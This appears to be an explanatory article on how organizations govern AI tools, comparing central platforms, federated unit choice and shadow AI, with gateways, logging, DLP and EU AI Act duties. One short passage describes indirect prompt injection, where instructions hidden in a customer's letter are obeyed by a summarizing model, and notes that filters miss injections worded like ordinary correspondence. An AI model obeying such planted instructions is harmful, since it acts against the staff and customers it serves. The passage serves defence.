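# Centralized and federated AI deployment in organizations: effects on control and oversight

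## What centralized and federated AI deployment mean

Centralized and federated deployment are two ways for an organization to divide authority over the AI tools its staff use. In a centralized deployment, the organization expects everyone to use a central AI platform, one AI service that a central team runs or contracts. In a federated deployment, the units (departments, divisions, regional offices) choose and run their own tools, but the center sets the rules, records and services they work within. In a decentralized deployment, each unit chooses, buys and runs its AI tools alone. The choice affects whether the organization can see how people use AI, how soon it notices problems, and how much unapproved use there is.

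A claims handler at an insurance company might need to summarize a forty-page customer file before a phone call. If the handler uses the central AI platform, the central IT team has approved the tool and keeps a record of the request, so it can find out when someone pastes in a file that should never have gone to an AI model. But the team is badly placed to notice that a summary left out the customer's heart condition, because nobody on the team knows the file.

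Suppose instead that the head of claims bought a summarizing tool for the department. The vendor keeps the record, which the department can consult if the contract allows. Colleagues who run similar files through the tool every day have a fair chance of catching the missing heart condition. But the company's security team may not hear of a leak at the vendor until the head of claims forwards an email about it.

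When the handler uses a personal chatbot account on their phone, nobody has approved that use. The record is stored in a private chat history and on the provider's servers, where the insurer cannot access it. Only the handler could notice a mistake, and they have a reason not to mention it.

### Who decides what

Information systems research has an established theory of who approves technology, which Peter Weill and Jeanne Ross of MIT developed in the early 2000s. *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004) is the article-length version. The theory distinguishes a decision right, which is the recognized authority to make a given kind of decision, from an input right, which is only a right to advise. Weill also separates governance from management. For example, choosing a summarizing tool for the claims department is management, while deciding who may choose it is governance.

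Weill counts five major IT decisions that a large enterprise has to make. Each has a counterpart for AI:

- IT principles are high-level statements about how the business uses IT. For AI: may staff put customer data into a model at all, and which outputs must a person check?
- IT architecture is the set of technical choices, policies and rules that systems have to fit. For AI: which models the organization permits, how they reach company data, and whether requests must pass through an AI gateway, software that can check, log or block them on the way to the model.
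- IT infrastructure strategies concern shared services such as the network and the help desk. For AI: a common chat assistant, the gateway itself, the store of logs and the people who look after them.
- Business application needs are what the business requires from the software it buys or builds. For AI: whether claims should summarize files with a model, and with which tool.
- IT investment and prioritization covers how much to spend and where. For AI: who gets money for licenses, and which pilot projects continue.

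Six governance archetypes describe who can hold the right to each of these. In a business monarchy senior business executives decide for the whole enterprise, and in an IT monarchy IT executives do. Under the feudal archetype each unit head decides for the unit, much as English princes once ran their own estates. The federal archetype has senior executives and the units deciding together. An IT duopoly is an agreement between IT executives and one business group. In an anarchy, individuals or very small groups suit themselves. Weill surveyed 256 enterprises in 23 countries and found these shares, in percent, for the holders of decision rights:

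| Archetype | Principles | Architecture | Infrastructure | Application needs | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business monarchy | 27 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| IT monarchy | 18 | 73 | 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Feudal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Federal | 14 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| IT duopoly | 36 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| Anarchy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Most firms left the technical questions to technical people. Application needs were far more scattered, and they were the only decision that a sizeable share of firms handled on feudal lines. This is also the decision at stake when the head of claims buys a summarizing tool. (Weill goes on to relate the archetypes to profit and growth.)

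The bottom row needs careful reading because the answers date from 2002 and more than 95% of them came from chief information officers, who could report only arrangements they knew about. The handler with the private account fits Weill's definition of anarchy, even if the company's official arrangement is different.

Weill and Ross turned the same grid into a one-page matrix that a firm can fill in for itself. Firms needed such a tool because, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance*, on average only one in three senior managers knew how their company governed its IT. Weill's example is State Street, a financial services company whose chief executive wanted its separate units to look like one firm to clients. An executive committee decided on principles and investment, IT executives decided on architecture and infrastructure, and a duopoly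 of unit leaders and IT staff decided on application needs.

Here is how the matrix might look for AI at an invented insurer, Tarn Mutual, where the claims handler works.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides, and what | Archetype |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Unit heads, lawyers, staff representatives | The executive committee: customer data may go only to tools on a list | Business monarchy |
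| AI architecture | The security team, IT staff in the units | The chief information officer and senior IT managers: every request passes through the gateway | IT monarchy |
| AI infrastructure | Unit heads | The same IT managers: one log store and one sign-on for all tools | IT monarchy |
| AI application needs | Staff of the unit | Each unit head: claims picks a summarizing tool from the list, sales a drafting tool | Feudal |
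| AI investment | Finance, central IT | The executive committee and the unit heads together: a yearly AI budget | Federal |

Tarn has a federated deployment, and no single archetype describes it. This classification depends mostly on the row on application needs. If the chief information officer also chose the applications, and chose one for everybody, Tarn would have a central AI platform. If the unit heads also decided architecture and infrastructure, the deployment would be decentralized, and the common gateway and log store would probably be removed.

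Real companies divide responsibility between the center and the units in other ways. One New Zealand, a telecommunications provider, was using more than fifty AI agents in early 2026 (an AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools). According to MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the center where Weill works, the company's units define the problem that each AI use should solve. A central team owns the data foundations and the architecture. It also delivers the agents, whereas at Tarn the units would arrange their own. Each agent must have a named business owner who answers for its results before it goes into service.

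### Three meanings of "centralized"

The matrix covers decisions only. A company can also centralize the machinery or the records, and people use the same word for all three.

The distinction is older than AI. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, reviewed nearly twenty years of argument about where to put an organization's computers. He separated centralization of control (who makes the decisions), physical location (where the operations are) and function (which part of the organization holds a given responsibility). King illustrates function with accounting, where units can report all their financial data to one office, or keep their own books and report only totals. Records of AI use can be handled in the same two ways. Tarn's central team could receive every prompt and answer, or the claims department could keep its conversations and report a monthly count of users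 and incidents.

An AI deployment can be centralized in some respects and federated in others, so it helps to ask separately who decides, where the tool runs and who sees the records. *Business-managed IT* (Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues, 2018) describes a German commercial bank that deliberately combined the two approaches. Its units decided what to build and connected their own applications to the bank's data through a self-service platform provided by the IT department. The IT department ran the technical layer and its security, and the platform automatically produced documentation and logs, so the center could see what units had connected without having chosen it. A company can also centralize the decision without central oversight of use. For example, a chief executive can sign one contract for a company-wide chatbot, and nobody in the company may ever turn on the conversation logs.

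King thought the old debate was really about control. But the oversight benefit King lists, close monitoring of work and adjustment to fit the wider organization, comes from centralizing function rather than control. A central team that receives every record but makes few decisions may therefore oversee more than one that chooses the tool but never reads the logs.

### "Federal" and "federated"

"Federated" is easily confused with "federal", Weill's name for an archetype in which the center and its units make decisions together, like a country and its states, and nobody acts until they agree. Weill calls it probably the hardest archetype to use, since unit leaders and enterprise leaders want different things and bonuses usually depend on the unit's results.

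In current writing on AI, "federated" usually has a looser meaning, which comes partly from data mesh, a way of organizing company data in which each business team owns the data from its own area. *Data Mesh Principles and Logical Architecture* includes "federated computational governance" among its four principles. InfoQ (2020) explains that team representatives and the owners of the shared platform agree on rules that all teams must follow, and each team controls its own area within those rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends a similar arrangement for AI agents. A central council sets the standards and keeps a register of agents. A unit that builds a simple agent must register it, document its owner and measure its use, but does not need the council's approval before deployment.

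Federal and federated arrangements differ in how long the claims department waits for a tool. Under a federal arrangement, the department waits for a group to consider the summarizing tool, and the head of claims has one voice among several in that group. Under a federated one, the head of claims chooses a tool that meets the rules, enters it in the register and starts work. An organization can use both. A council on which the units sit is a federal body in Weill's sense because the units make the rules jointly, and each unit then makes its own decisions within those rules.

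Estimates of how common each pattern is are rough. *Enterprise IT Operating Models in the AI Era* (Thorogood and Woerner, 2025) sorted 152 enterprises into four operating models. In 18%, central IT owned most of the platforms. Another 33% combined strong central platforms with units that drove their own innovation, which is close to federated deployment. In 16%, the units led and central IT handled security and the links between systems. In the remaining 33%, the units kept many technology decisions and the center supplied some governance and shared tools. The paper classified firms by their scores on measures such as software reuse and decision speed, and did not ask directly who held which decision rights. The shares also describe IT in general, and firms may well treat AI differently.

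### Covert and overt use

None of these arrangements covers what employees do without telling anyone. Kopper and colleagues sort technology outside the IT department by how openly people use it. They call a system overt if the relevant people, such as senior management or the IT department, know about it, monitor it and enforce the existing controls, and covert if those people do not know it exists.

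Shadow IT is technology that employees or units use without the IT department's knowledge or approval, while business-managed IT is technology that a unit runs with the department's knowledge. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies, uses this distinction. An organization can divide tasks, set standards and assign support for business-managed IT, but not for systems it doesn't know about.

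The same summarizing tool is business-managed IT if the head of claims told the IT department about it, and shadow IT if not.

In practice, some arrangements fall between the two. At a German electronics company, marketing staff bought an online service to manage trade fairs. Some managers in IT, marketing and sales knew about it, but the compliance department and marketing's own management did not, and nobody monitored it. At an engineering company in the same set of cases, employees built an order system in the early 2000s that grew to several hundred users. The IT department took over its main servers once more people knew about it, but an IT manager still admitted not really knowing which processes depended on it.

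Shadow AI is AI use at work that the organization has not approved. A private chatbot account is still shadow AI if a team leader knows about it and ignores it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists the usual routes: consumer tools, personal accounts, and AI features embedded in enterprise software. For example, a company may have approved a document editor years before the vendor added a button that sends text to a language model. An employee who presses the button may believe that it is a sanctioned tool, meaning an AI tool the organization has approved for work. A personal account may be for the same product the company has licensed, but without the company's logging and contract terms.

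Surveys find that many people hide their use of AI at work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. It also cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. These figures overlap with shadow AI but don't measure it, since people may also hide their use of the company's own assistant.

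### What oversight has to catch

The term "control" often covers three tasks. Monitoring means routinely collecting and reviewing information on who uses which AI tools, with what data and for what purpose. Incident detection means noticing a specific problem early enough to act on it. Misuse prevention means stopping an action before it happens by limiting access, removing sensitive data or blocking a request. One common tool is data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects or blocks sensitive data leaving approved systems.

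*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a healthcare organization that combines monitoring, detection and prevention at one point. It placed proxy services, a form of AI gateway, directly in front of its language models. The proxies log every interaction, analyze outputs for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and filter for policy violations. Many tools do less. FinGPT, a financial firm's in-house chat tool described in the same briefing, logged conversations, masked personal details and blocked outbound internet traffic. This amounts to monitoring and prevention but not detection, because a person has to read the logs, or a program has to search them, to find a problem.

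How much each task helps depends on the kind of problem. The first kind is the well-meaning mistake. Samsung engineers made such mistakes in 2023, when they pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company responded with a ban on generative AI. Canale and Soulis note that people who adopt unapproved technology are rarely malicious, so well-meaning mistakes probably cause much of the harm from shadow AI. Because these employees aren't trying to get around anything, a warning when they paste may be enough. Such measures do less to prevent errors of content. The summary that leaves out the heart condition passes every data loss prevention filter because nothing in it breaks a rule.

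An employee who deliberately misuses AI might ask an assistant to collect the addresses of wealthy customers to sell. The request can look like ordinary work, so a filter may let it through, and the record of who asked for what becomes the main evidence. An employee who knows that the company's tool keeps such a record has a strong reason to use a personal account instead.

An outside attacker doesn't need an employee's cooperation and may steal a password for the claims department's tool or break into its vendor. AI adds another route, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a document, and a model that reads the document treats them as commands. If a letter in the customer's file contained such instructions, the handler could trigger them without doing anything wrong, just by asking for a summary.

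## The case for one central AI platform

The simplest way to catch mistakes, misuse and hidden instructions is to send all AI use through one place and watch that place. Security teams often favor this. Auditors and researchers on critical infrastructure supply much of the reasoning, though they do not always recommend a single AI service for everyone. The argument has four premises:

1. Control needs a record. An organization cannot stop, correct or explain a use of AI that it knows nothing about.
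2. Only a common route gives a complete record. If units connect to AI services separately, each connection leaves its own kind of log, or none.
3. Scarce expertise goes further in one team. Few units can employ someone who understands attacks on language models, but the whole organization can.
4. One fix protects everyone. When all requests take the same route, a new rule covers every unit at once.

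The conclusion is that the organization should adopt a central AI platform.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations need a record of their AI systems because they "cannot govern what they cannot see". The paper criticizes audits in which staff fill in forms and collect screenshots, because the list of AI systems is out of date before the auditor reads it, and proposes that software collect the evidence continuously. *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adds a reason specific to regulated industries, based on interviews with managers at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services. Regulators expect such operators to reconstruct what happened after an incident, but informal AI use leaves little evidence to do this with. An operator can therefore appear compliant without being able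 to prove it, which the researchers call "assurance erosion". The managers reported no major incidents, so what operators have lost so far is mostly evidence.

The case for a common route comes largely from companies that build one. Microsoft, which sells an AI gateway, warns in *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* that without one, each agent connects directly to its model and the organization has no central way to enforce consistent controls. But an organization can also keep a record of its AI systems without a common route. Bandara and colleagues propose software that reads the monitoring services engineers already use and registers any AI system it finds there, whatever route that system takes. It would miss systems whose developers never turned monitoring on, so a common route probably still gives the fuller record.

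### One request, step by step

In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the gateway they run at PayPal. More than 12,000 developers use it to reach over 100 models. Suppose Tarn Mutual had a gateway like this, and the claims handler asked for a summary of the forty-page file.

The gateway checks the internal credential sent with the request and rejects callers without a valid one. Because applications use these credentials, none of them holds the model vendor's key, so a leaked configuration file cannot expose it. The check does not detect whether someone has stolen a handler's credential, and it may not even identify the handler. At PayPal, a developer's token identifies a person, but a business application presents its own credential, and the gateway attributes the call to the application. If the summarizing tool worked that way,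 Tarn would need the tool's own log to find out who made the request.

Next the gateway checks whether this caller may use this model. PayPal's rules for people name organizational leaders instead of teams. The gateway looks up the caller's reporting line in the staff directory, so permissions stay up to date through a reorganization. A caller who requests a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as one who requests a nonexistent model. The check can keep the claims department from using an unvetted model, but the claims system controls whether the handler may open this customer's file. The check also cannot determine why a caller wants to use a model. One manager in the CSIRO interviews described how AI analysis could reveal what a colleague earns without breaking any access rule.

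For uses whose data require it, PayPal runs data loss prevention checks before a request leaves the company. Pattern rules look for fixed formats, and a model that PayPal hosts itself analyzes the context, since the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the policy for that use, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive passage, or replaces each value with an invented one in the same format and restores the original in the answer. Replacing values interferes less with the task than masking them, because a model cannot apply an age rule to a masked date of birth. If the check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request.

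Sasidharan and colleagues state that detection is probabilistic and reduces exposure without ruling it out. Claims work is also difficult to filter because the summary has to include the customer's health details, so a filter strict enough to stop every disclosure would also stop the work. Other content checks look for harmful text or suspicious instructions in the prompt. They can catch a crude injection in a customer's letter but may miss an instruction worded like ordinary correspondence.

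The gateway then attaches the vendor's credential and forwards the request. In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median delay of four milliseconds. The caller does not need to know where the model runs, so if a vendor had a breach, Tarn could move the claims tool to another vendor without rebuilding it. None of these steps checks whether the answer is right for the task, so a summary that left out the heart condition would still get through.

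After the call, the gateway writes a log entry. PayPal's first version held these records in a queue in memory and lost some of them without warning, for example when the queue was full or a user disconnected early. The company moved the record into the log of the proxy that carries the traffic, which also covers interrupted and refused requests, so an employee who keeps trying forbidden models will show up. Each entry gives the user or application, the model, the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and the cost, but not the text of the prompt. From the log, Tarn could tell that the claims tool sent a very long document on Tuesday morning, but not which customer it concerned. Tarn could store prompts as well, but it would then have a second collection of sensitive files to protect.

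A gateway should alert people to some events. PayPal's gateway logs each data loss prevention event for security monitoring and emails employees who approach a spending limit. Alerts can speed up the response to a leak, but they depend on rules written in advance, so a new kind of misuse may not trigger an alert.

The last step is cutting off access. PayPal's central administrators can disable a model for the whole company. A unit's administrator can disable it for that unit but cannot re-enable a model that the central administrators have locked. For a single employee, Tarn would revoke the credential. Cutting off access blocks future requests, but it cannot retrieve files already sent to the vendor, and someone has to decide when to do it.

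IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organizations offers some support for these checks. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports that 92% of those with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. But only 40% of all the organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so the 92% figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. The study also cannot show how often organizations without controls avoid a breach, because it included only organizations that had been breached.

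### One team of specialists, one fix

One argument for a central platform is that it lets units share specialists. Suppose Tarn has eight units, and the AI tools in each need a security specialist for one day a week. No unit head will hire for that, so the job will probably go to whoever in the unit is good with computers. Together the units need eight days of specialist work a week, enough to employ two people, who would see the problems of all eight units.

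Peng Huang, Henry Lucas and Che-Wei Liu argued for centralizing cybersecurity in general, in a study that found fewer breaches at universities with centralized IT decisions. *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), published by Maryland Smith, the business school where they did the work, summarizes their reasoning. A single unit can seldom afford a cybersecurity expert, while a central office can and also avoids duplicated effort. Huang adds that units learn from each other's problems, because once the central office knows of a weakness, it can send alerts and deploy countermeasures everywhere.

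AI adds work that a single unit would find hard to do alone. PayPal's gateway and its supporting services contain about 52,000 lines of code, plus 35,000 lines of tests. Model vendors also keep changing their interfaces, and PayPal's engineers have to decide how to handle each new field. A smaller firm would buy a gateway, but it would still need someone to configure it and keep up with new kinds of attack.

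A shared gateway also lets the specialists' work protect every department. If they found hidden instructions in a letter to the claims department, they could add a filter at the gateway that would also protect the personnel department when it summarizes job applications. PayPal distributes its rules to every copy of its gateway as one numbered package, and a rule written for a category of models automatically covers any model that administrators add to it later.

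A mistaken rule spreads just as far. PayPal therefore runs new controls in "shadow mode" first, where the gateway records what a rule would have blocked but lets the requests through. The gateway also holds the credentials for every model provider, and Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates risk and makes the gateway a high-value target.

The benefits of pooling specialists support having a central team more directly than they support having a single tool. Huang and colleagues argued that specialists matter most where systems are varied, because there is more to know. A central platform can also support varied work. PayPal's single gateway, for example, serves hundreds of different uses. Giving all staff a single AI service requires a further justification, usually that two specialists can examine one product far more thoroughly than they could examine thirty.

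Auditors are often less strict about centralization. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) recommends a central AI office, a committee that approves tools, and software that finds and lists the AI systems in use. The firm, which sells help with all three, also wants employees to choose from several vetted tools and warns that rigid control will stifle innovation.

### Records that the law requires

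An organization may also have to prove to an outsider that it was in control. The EU AI Act imposes such duties on deployers, meaning organizations that use an AI system in their work, when the system is high-risk. High-risk uses include hiring and credit assessment. A tool that ranks job applicants at Tarn would qualify, and the claims summarizer probably would not. Article 26 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 26* gives in full, requires a deployer to:

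- use the system according to its instructions, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system's operation, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- suspend the system if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay;
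- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they are under the deployer's control, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

Most of these duties are easier for a central team to meet. The team can set one retention period, knows which systems are high-risk, and can suspend them. Under decentralized deployment, the head of personnel would have to recognize that the ranking tool is high-risk, find out what logs the vendor keeps, and know whom to call when something goes wrong.

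The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 26 unchanged but postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

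Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has required all deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so deployers must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. National market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

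The Act does not require a central platform. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for human oversight. Its requirement that overseers be competent may even favor oversight by the units, since a recruiter can judge better than a security engineer whether a ranking of applicants makes sense. The gateway's log also differs from the logs that Article 26 covers, which the high-risk system itself generates. If a vendor hosts the ranking tool and calls its own model, the request may not pass through Tarn's gateway. The central team would then have to obtain the logs by contract, just as the personnel department would.

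An organization also needs more than logs to show that a person was in charge. It needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many firms point to an organizational chart instead, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

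### What has to be true

The case for a central platform assumes that most AI use passes through it. The National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes a discouraging figure from the telecommunications company Verizon's annual report on data breaches: 67% of users reach AI services on company devices through non-corporate accounts. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that frequent AI users rose from 15% to 45% of employees in a year. (One line of that release calls the whole 45% shadow AI, but the passage in the National Law Review counts authorized and unauthorized use together.)

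These figures do not separate firms with a central platform from firms without one, so defenders of central platforms can read them as showing what happens when a company offers no adequate AI tool. Either way, if two-thirds of Tarn's AI users worked through private accounts, even a perfect gateway log would cover only a minority of them, perhaps the more careful ones. Tarn could block public chatbots on company laptops, but not on the handler's own phone. Among the 27 Australian operators, only one reported no shadow AI, and its manager credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools.

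The case also depends on someone reading the alerts. One of the Australian operators counted more than 1,300 data loss prevention events in a month, or roughly sixty each working day. If each took ten minutes to check, that would be ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time job, before anyone investigated a real leak. A team can tune the rules to produce fewer alerts, but it will then miss some leaks. The person who reads an alert must also be able to act on it or know who can. In IBM's sample, only 19% of organizations coordinated their governance and security teams. In the others, an alert about the claims tool might reach an analyst who has no say over whether the department keeps using it.

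## The case for letting units choose their own AI tools

Tarn Mutual's head of claims might accept gateways and logs but still not want the central platform. The claims department knows what a good summary contains and which omissions cost money, while the central team serves every unit and has no experience settling claims. People who favor decentralized deployment think such a unit should buy its own tool, use it openly and take responsibility for the results. They also argue that refusing permission would not make the company safer, because staff would keep using AI without mentioning it.

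Their complaint about slow approval is easy to document. In the interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, one manager said that a company on five-year planning cycles is not nimble enough to adopt an emerging technology. Participants at an AI governance roundtable that the law firm Loeb held in early 2026 also named slowness as the main source of friction, but they did so whether their companies had centralized or federated structures. Appointing someone in claims to look after AI would not shorten the wait if that person still needed a committee's approval.

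### Why units go around the IT department

Most of the research behind the rest of the case is older than generative AI. Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 studies published between 2000 and 2018 and sorted the causes of shadow IT and business-managed IT into three groups. Enablers make it possible for a unit to get its own technology, motivators give it a reason to, and missing barriers mean that nothing stops it. The most common causes follow, with the share of studies that discuss each and an invented example from Tarn.

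| Group | Cause | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Technology is easy to get | 21% | The head of claims subscribes to a summarizer online in ten minutes |
| Enabler | Staff know more about IT | 17% | A handler already uses a chatbot at home |
| Motivator | The IT department and the unit misunderstand each other | 41% | IT wants a full specification for a two-week trial |
| Motivator | Official systems fall short | 41% | The official assistant cannot read scanned letters |
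| Motivator | Staff want to do well, and colleagues set an example | 30% | The fastest handler uses an unapproved tool |
| Motivator | The IT department is slow | 21% | The request from claims is eleventh in the queue |
| Motivator | The local tool looks cheaper | 19% | A monthly fee fits the department's budget |
| Missing barrier | No rule, or a weak one, forbids it | 12% | The IT policy predates chatbots |
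| Missing barrier | Staff do not know the rule | 8% | The policy is on page 40 of the handbook |

The percentages are shares of studies, so they show how often researchers discuss each cause, not how often it occurs. Of the 107 studies, 45 are case or interview studies and only five are experiments. Still, about half as many studies mention slowness as mention misunderstanding or poor systems. Even with a faster queue, the handlers would still have an assistant that cannot read scanned letters.

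The missing barriers give less support to the case for letting units choose their own tools. In one of the studies, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not know it, so they need a clearer rule more than freedom to choose.

Benefits appear in 54% of the studies and risks in 59%. The benefits researchers mention most often are productivity (33%), innovation (25%) and agility (16%). The most common risks are security and privacy (33%), poor integration and inconsistent data (28%), duplicated effort (26%) and loss of control (22%). Researchers also mention continuity (15%), because often only one or two employees understand the system, and it may fail when they leave.

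Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on unapproved systems is unreasonable in most organizations because it would forfeit their benefits. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, which could well include an insurer. Improving the official system may not end unapproved use. In one experiment they cite, people who used a shadow system found the mandatory system just as useful as non-users did.

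The review's introduction also states that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT, but it cites a 2015 news article for this, so the claim is not a result of the 107 studies. An article with the same headline, TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports a study by the network equipment company Cisco. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used 51 cloud services on average, but network traffic showed 730. The companies were customers of a Cisco service that looks for shadow IT, and may have had more of it than most. CIO Dive reports that Andras Cser, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disagreed with a later Cisco count and gave a lower estimate.

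Even if Cisco's ratio is too high, the underestimation is plausible. It matters to the units' case because a company that forbids local tools may no longer know when they are being used. AI is even easier to obtain than cloud services were in 2015, and in a 2025 global study that Canale and Soulis cite, employees relied more on free public AI tools (70%) than on their employer's (42%).

### Open and hidden systems

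The units' claim to be safer depends on distinguishing local tools that the IT department knows about from those it does not. Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues (2018), in *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, separated the two because the older term, "shadow IT", did not fit systems they kept encountering. Some had begun in secret and later become known, while units had run others openly from the start. "Shadow IT" also carries a stigma, which makes it awkward for a manager to admit that a local system is useful and should continue.

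A company can address the risks of a hidden system only through general measures such as policies, training and monitoring. Klotz and colleagues add that units can gain the benefits whether the system is hidden or open, but that the company can manage the risks better if it is open. This is a reasoned expectation, since the review did not compare incident rates for open and hidden systems.

A large German retailer let its e-commerce department work completely separately from central IT and set its own technical rules, such as buying software for anything outside its core business. In 2011 the department began to build its own web shop, with the board's backing and a budget of tens of millions of euros. The board was willing to let one department try because an attempt to consolidate IT across the whole group had just failed and nobody knew what online retail would look like in five years.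 The shop opened in 2013 and came to handle more than 90% of the company's order volume. The department still had to keep persuading the board that the separation was worthwhile.

The department grew from 100 people to 250, including programmers and test managers. Tarn's claims department has no such staff, so it could copy the openness but would depend on a vendor for the expertise.

Marketing staff at an electronics company bought their own trade fair tool because they were overwhelmed with scheduling, no existing system suited them, and they had run into bottlenecks in the IT department before. About ten people used the tool. One member of the IT organization saw no need to spend IT resources on it until marketing knew whether it would keep using it. A local trial can therefore save central IT work, but this tool held client and employee data and nobody was monitoring it.

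Kopper and colleagues warn that a unit can run a system openly and still do harm, for example if it built the system to show its power over a weak IT department. They acknowledge that short case descriptions like these can help refine a concept but cannot test it.

### The nearest reviewer

The oversight argument starts from the mistakes that a gateway misses. If a summary omits a heart condition recorded in the file, it breaks no rule, so somebody has to compare the two to catch the omission. Defenders of a central platform also accept this.

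The argument also assumes that the comparison takes knowledge of the work. Anyone could notice that a summary covers the wrong customer's file, but it takes a claims handler to see that an old prescription implies a heart condition and that the condition changes what the company owes.

The argument also depends on this knowledge being hard to transfer. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to transfer between people and "general" when it is easy. An organization can either transfer the knowledge to the person making the decision or let the person who has the knowledge decide. The economist Friedrich Hayek used similar reasoning in 1945 to argue against central planning of the economy.

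Jensen and Meckling also explain why one missing fact can be so hard to supply. Claims could have told the central team about that prescription in one sentence, but before the mistake nobody knew which sentence would matter, so claims would have had to pass on everything it knew about prescriptions. The engineering company with the homemade order system faced the same problem. One of its IT managers saw no chance of the IT department acquiring the necessary business knowledge, so the company moved the servers, databases and access controls to IT and left the drawings and calculations with the engineers.

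New technology can weaken this premise. Jensen and Meckling describe Mrs. Fields, a cookie company whose headquarters used computers to monitor its stores closely and direct them hour by hour. A central team with good examples of past claims, and perhaps a model to search them, could likewise learn to catch more of the errors.

If the premises hold, people in the unit should review the output. To show that they should also choose the tool, the argument must add that reviewers will achieve little if they cannot change or drop a bad one. Without that premise, Tarn could keep one platform for everybody and ask claims handlers to report its mistakes.

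### A hospital department and a payroll office

Hospitals are a good test case because their patients differ from place to place. Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, has a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside validation in which the model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that hospitals should evaluate a model on the patients it will serve.

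Local review of a sepsis model usually makes more sense at the level of the hospital than the ward. A doctor on the ward can recognize a false alarm, but finding out how often the model misses patients who later develop sepsis means comparing its scores with the diagnoses of hundreds of patients. That work depends more on statistical skill than on bedside experience.

In practice, hospitals often share responsibility for evaluating AI. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 and that three-quarters made several bodies accountable for evaluating it. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* reports that 66% named a special committee or task force, 60% named division or department leaders, and only 41% named IT staff. However, people who are able to judge a tool may not do so. Of 2,425 US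 hospitals with predictive models, 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias.

A radiology department that lacks AI specialists can get some of the expertise it needs from its profession instead of a central IT team. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals take broadly trained tools, validate them on their own patients, adjust the threshold at which a tool flags a scan where necessary, and keep monitoring. The American College of Radiology runs programs that help with evaluation and monitoring.

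The local-knowledge argument looks weaker for payroll. Tax rates are general knowledge, and software can check the arithmetic. Canada's federal government acted on roughly that view when it centralized pay, without AI. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2018), the government eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions in departments and created 550 positions at one pay center, 460 of them for advisors. It also introduced new pay software called Phoenix and expected to save about $70 million a year.

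According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), problems soon emerged with overtime, shift work, acting pay (for temporarily doing a more senior job) and transfers between departments. In most of these cases, the right amount depends on specific knowledge of what a particular person did in a particular week. HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* reports that the pay center had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025.

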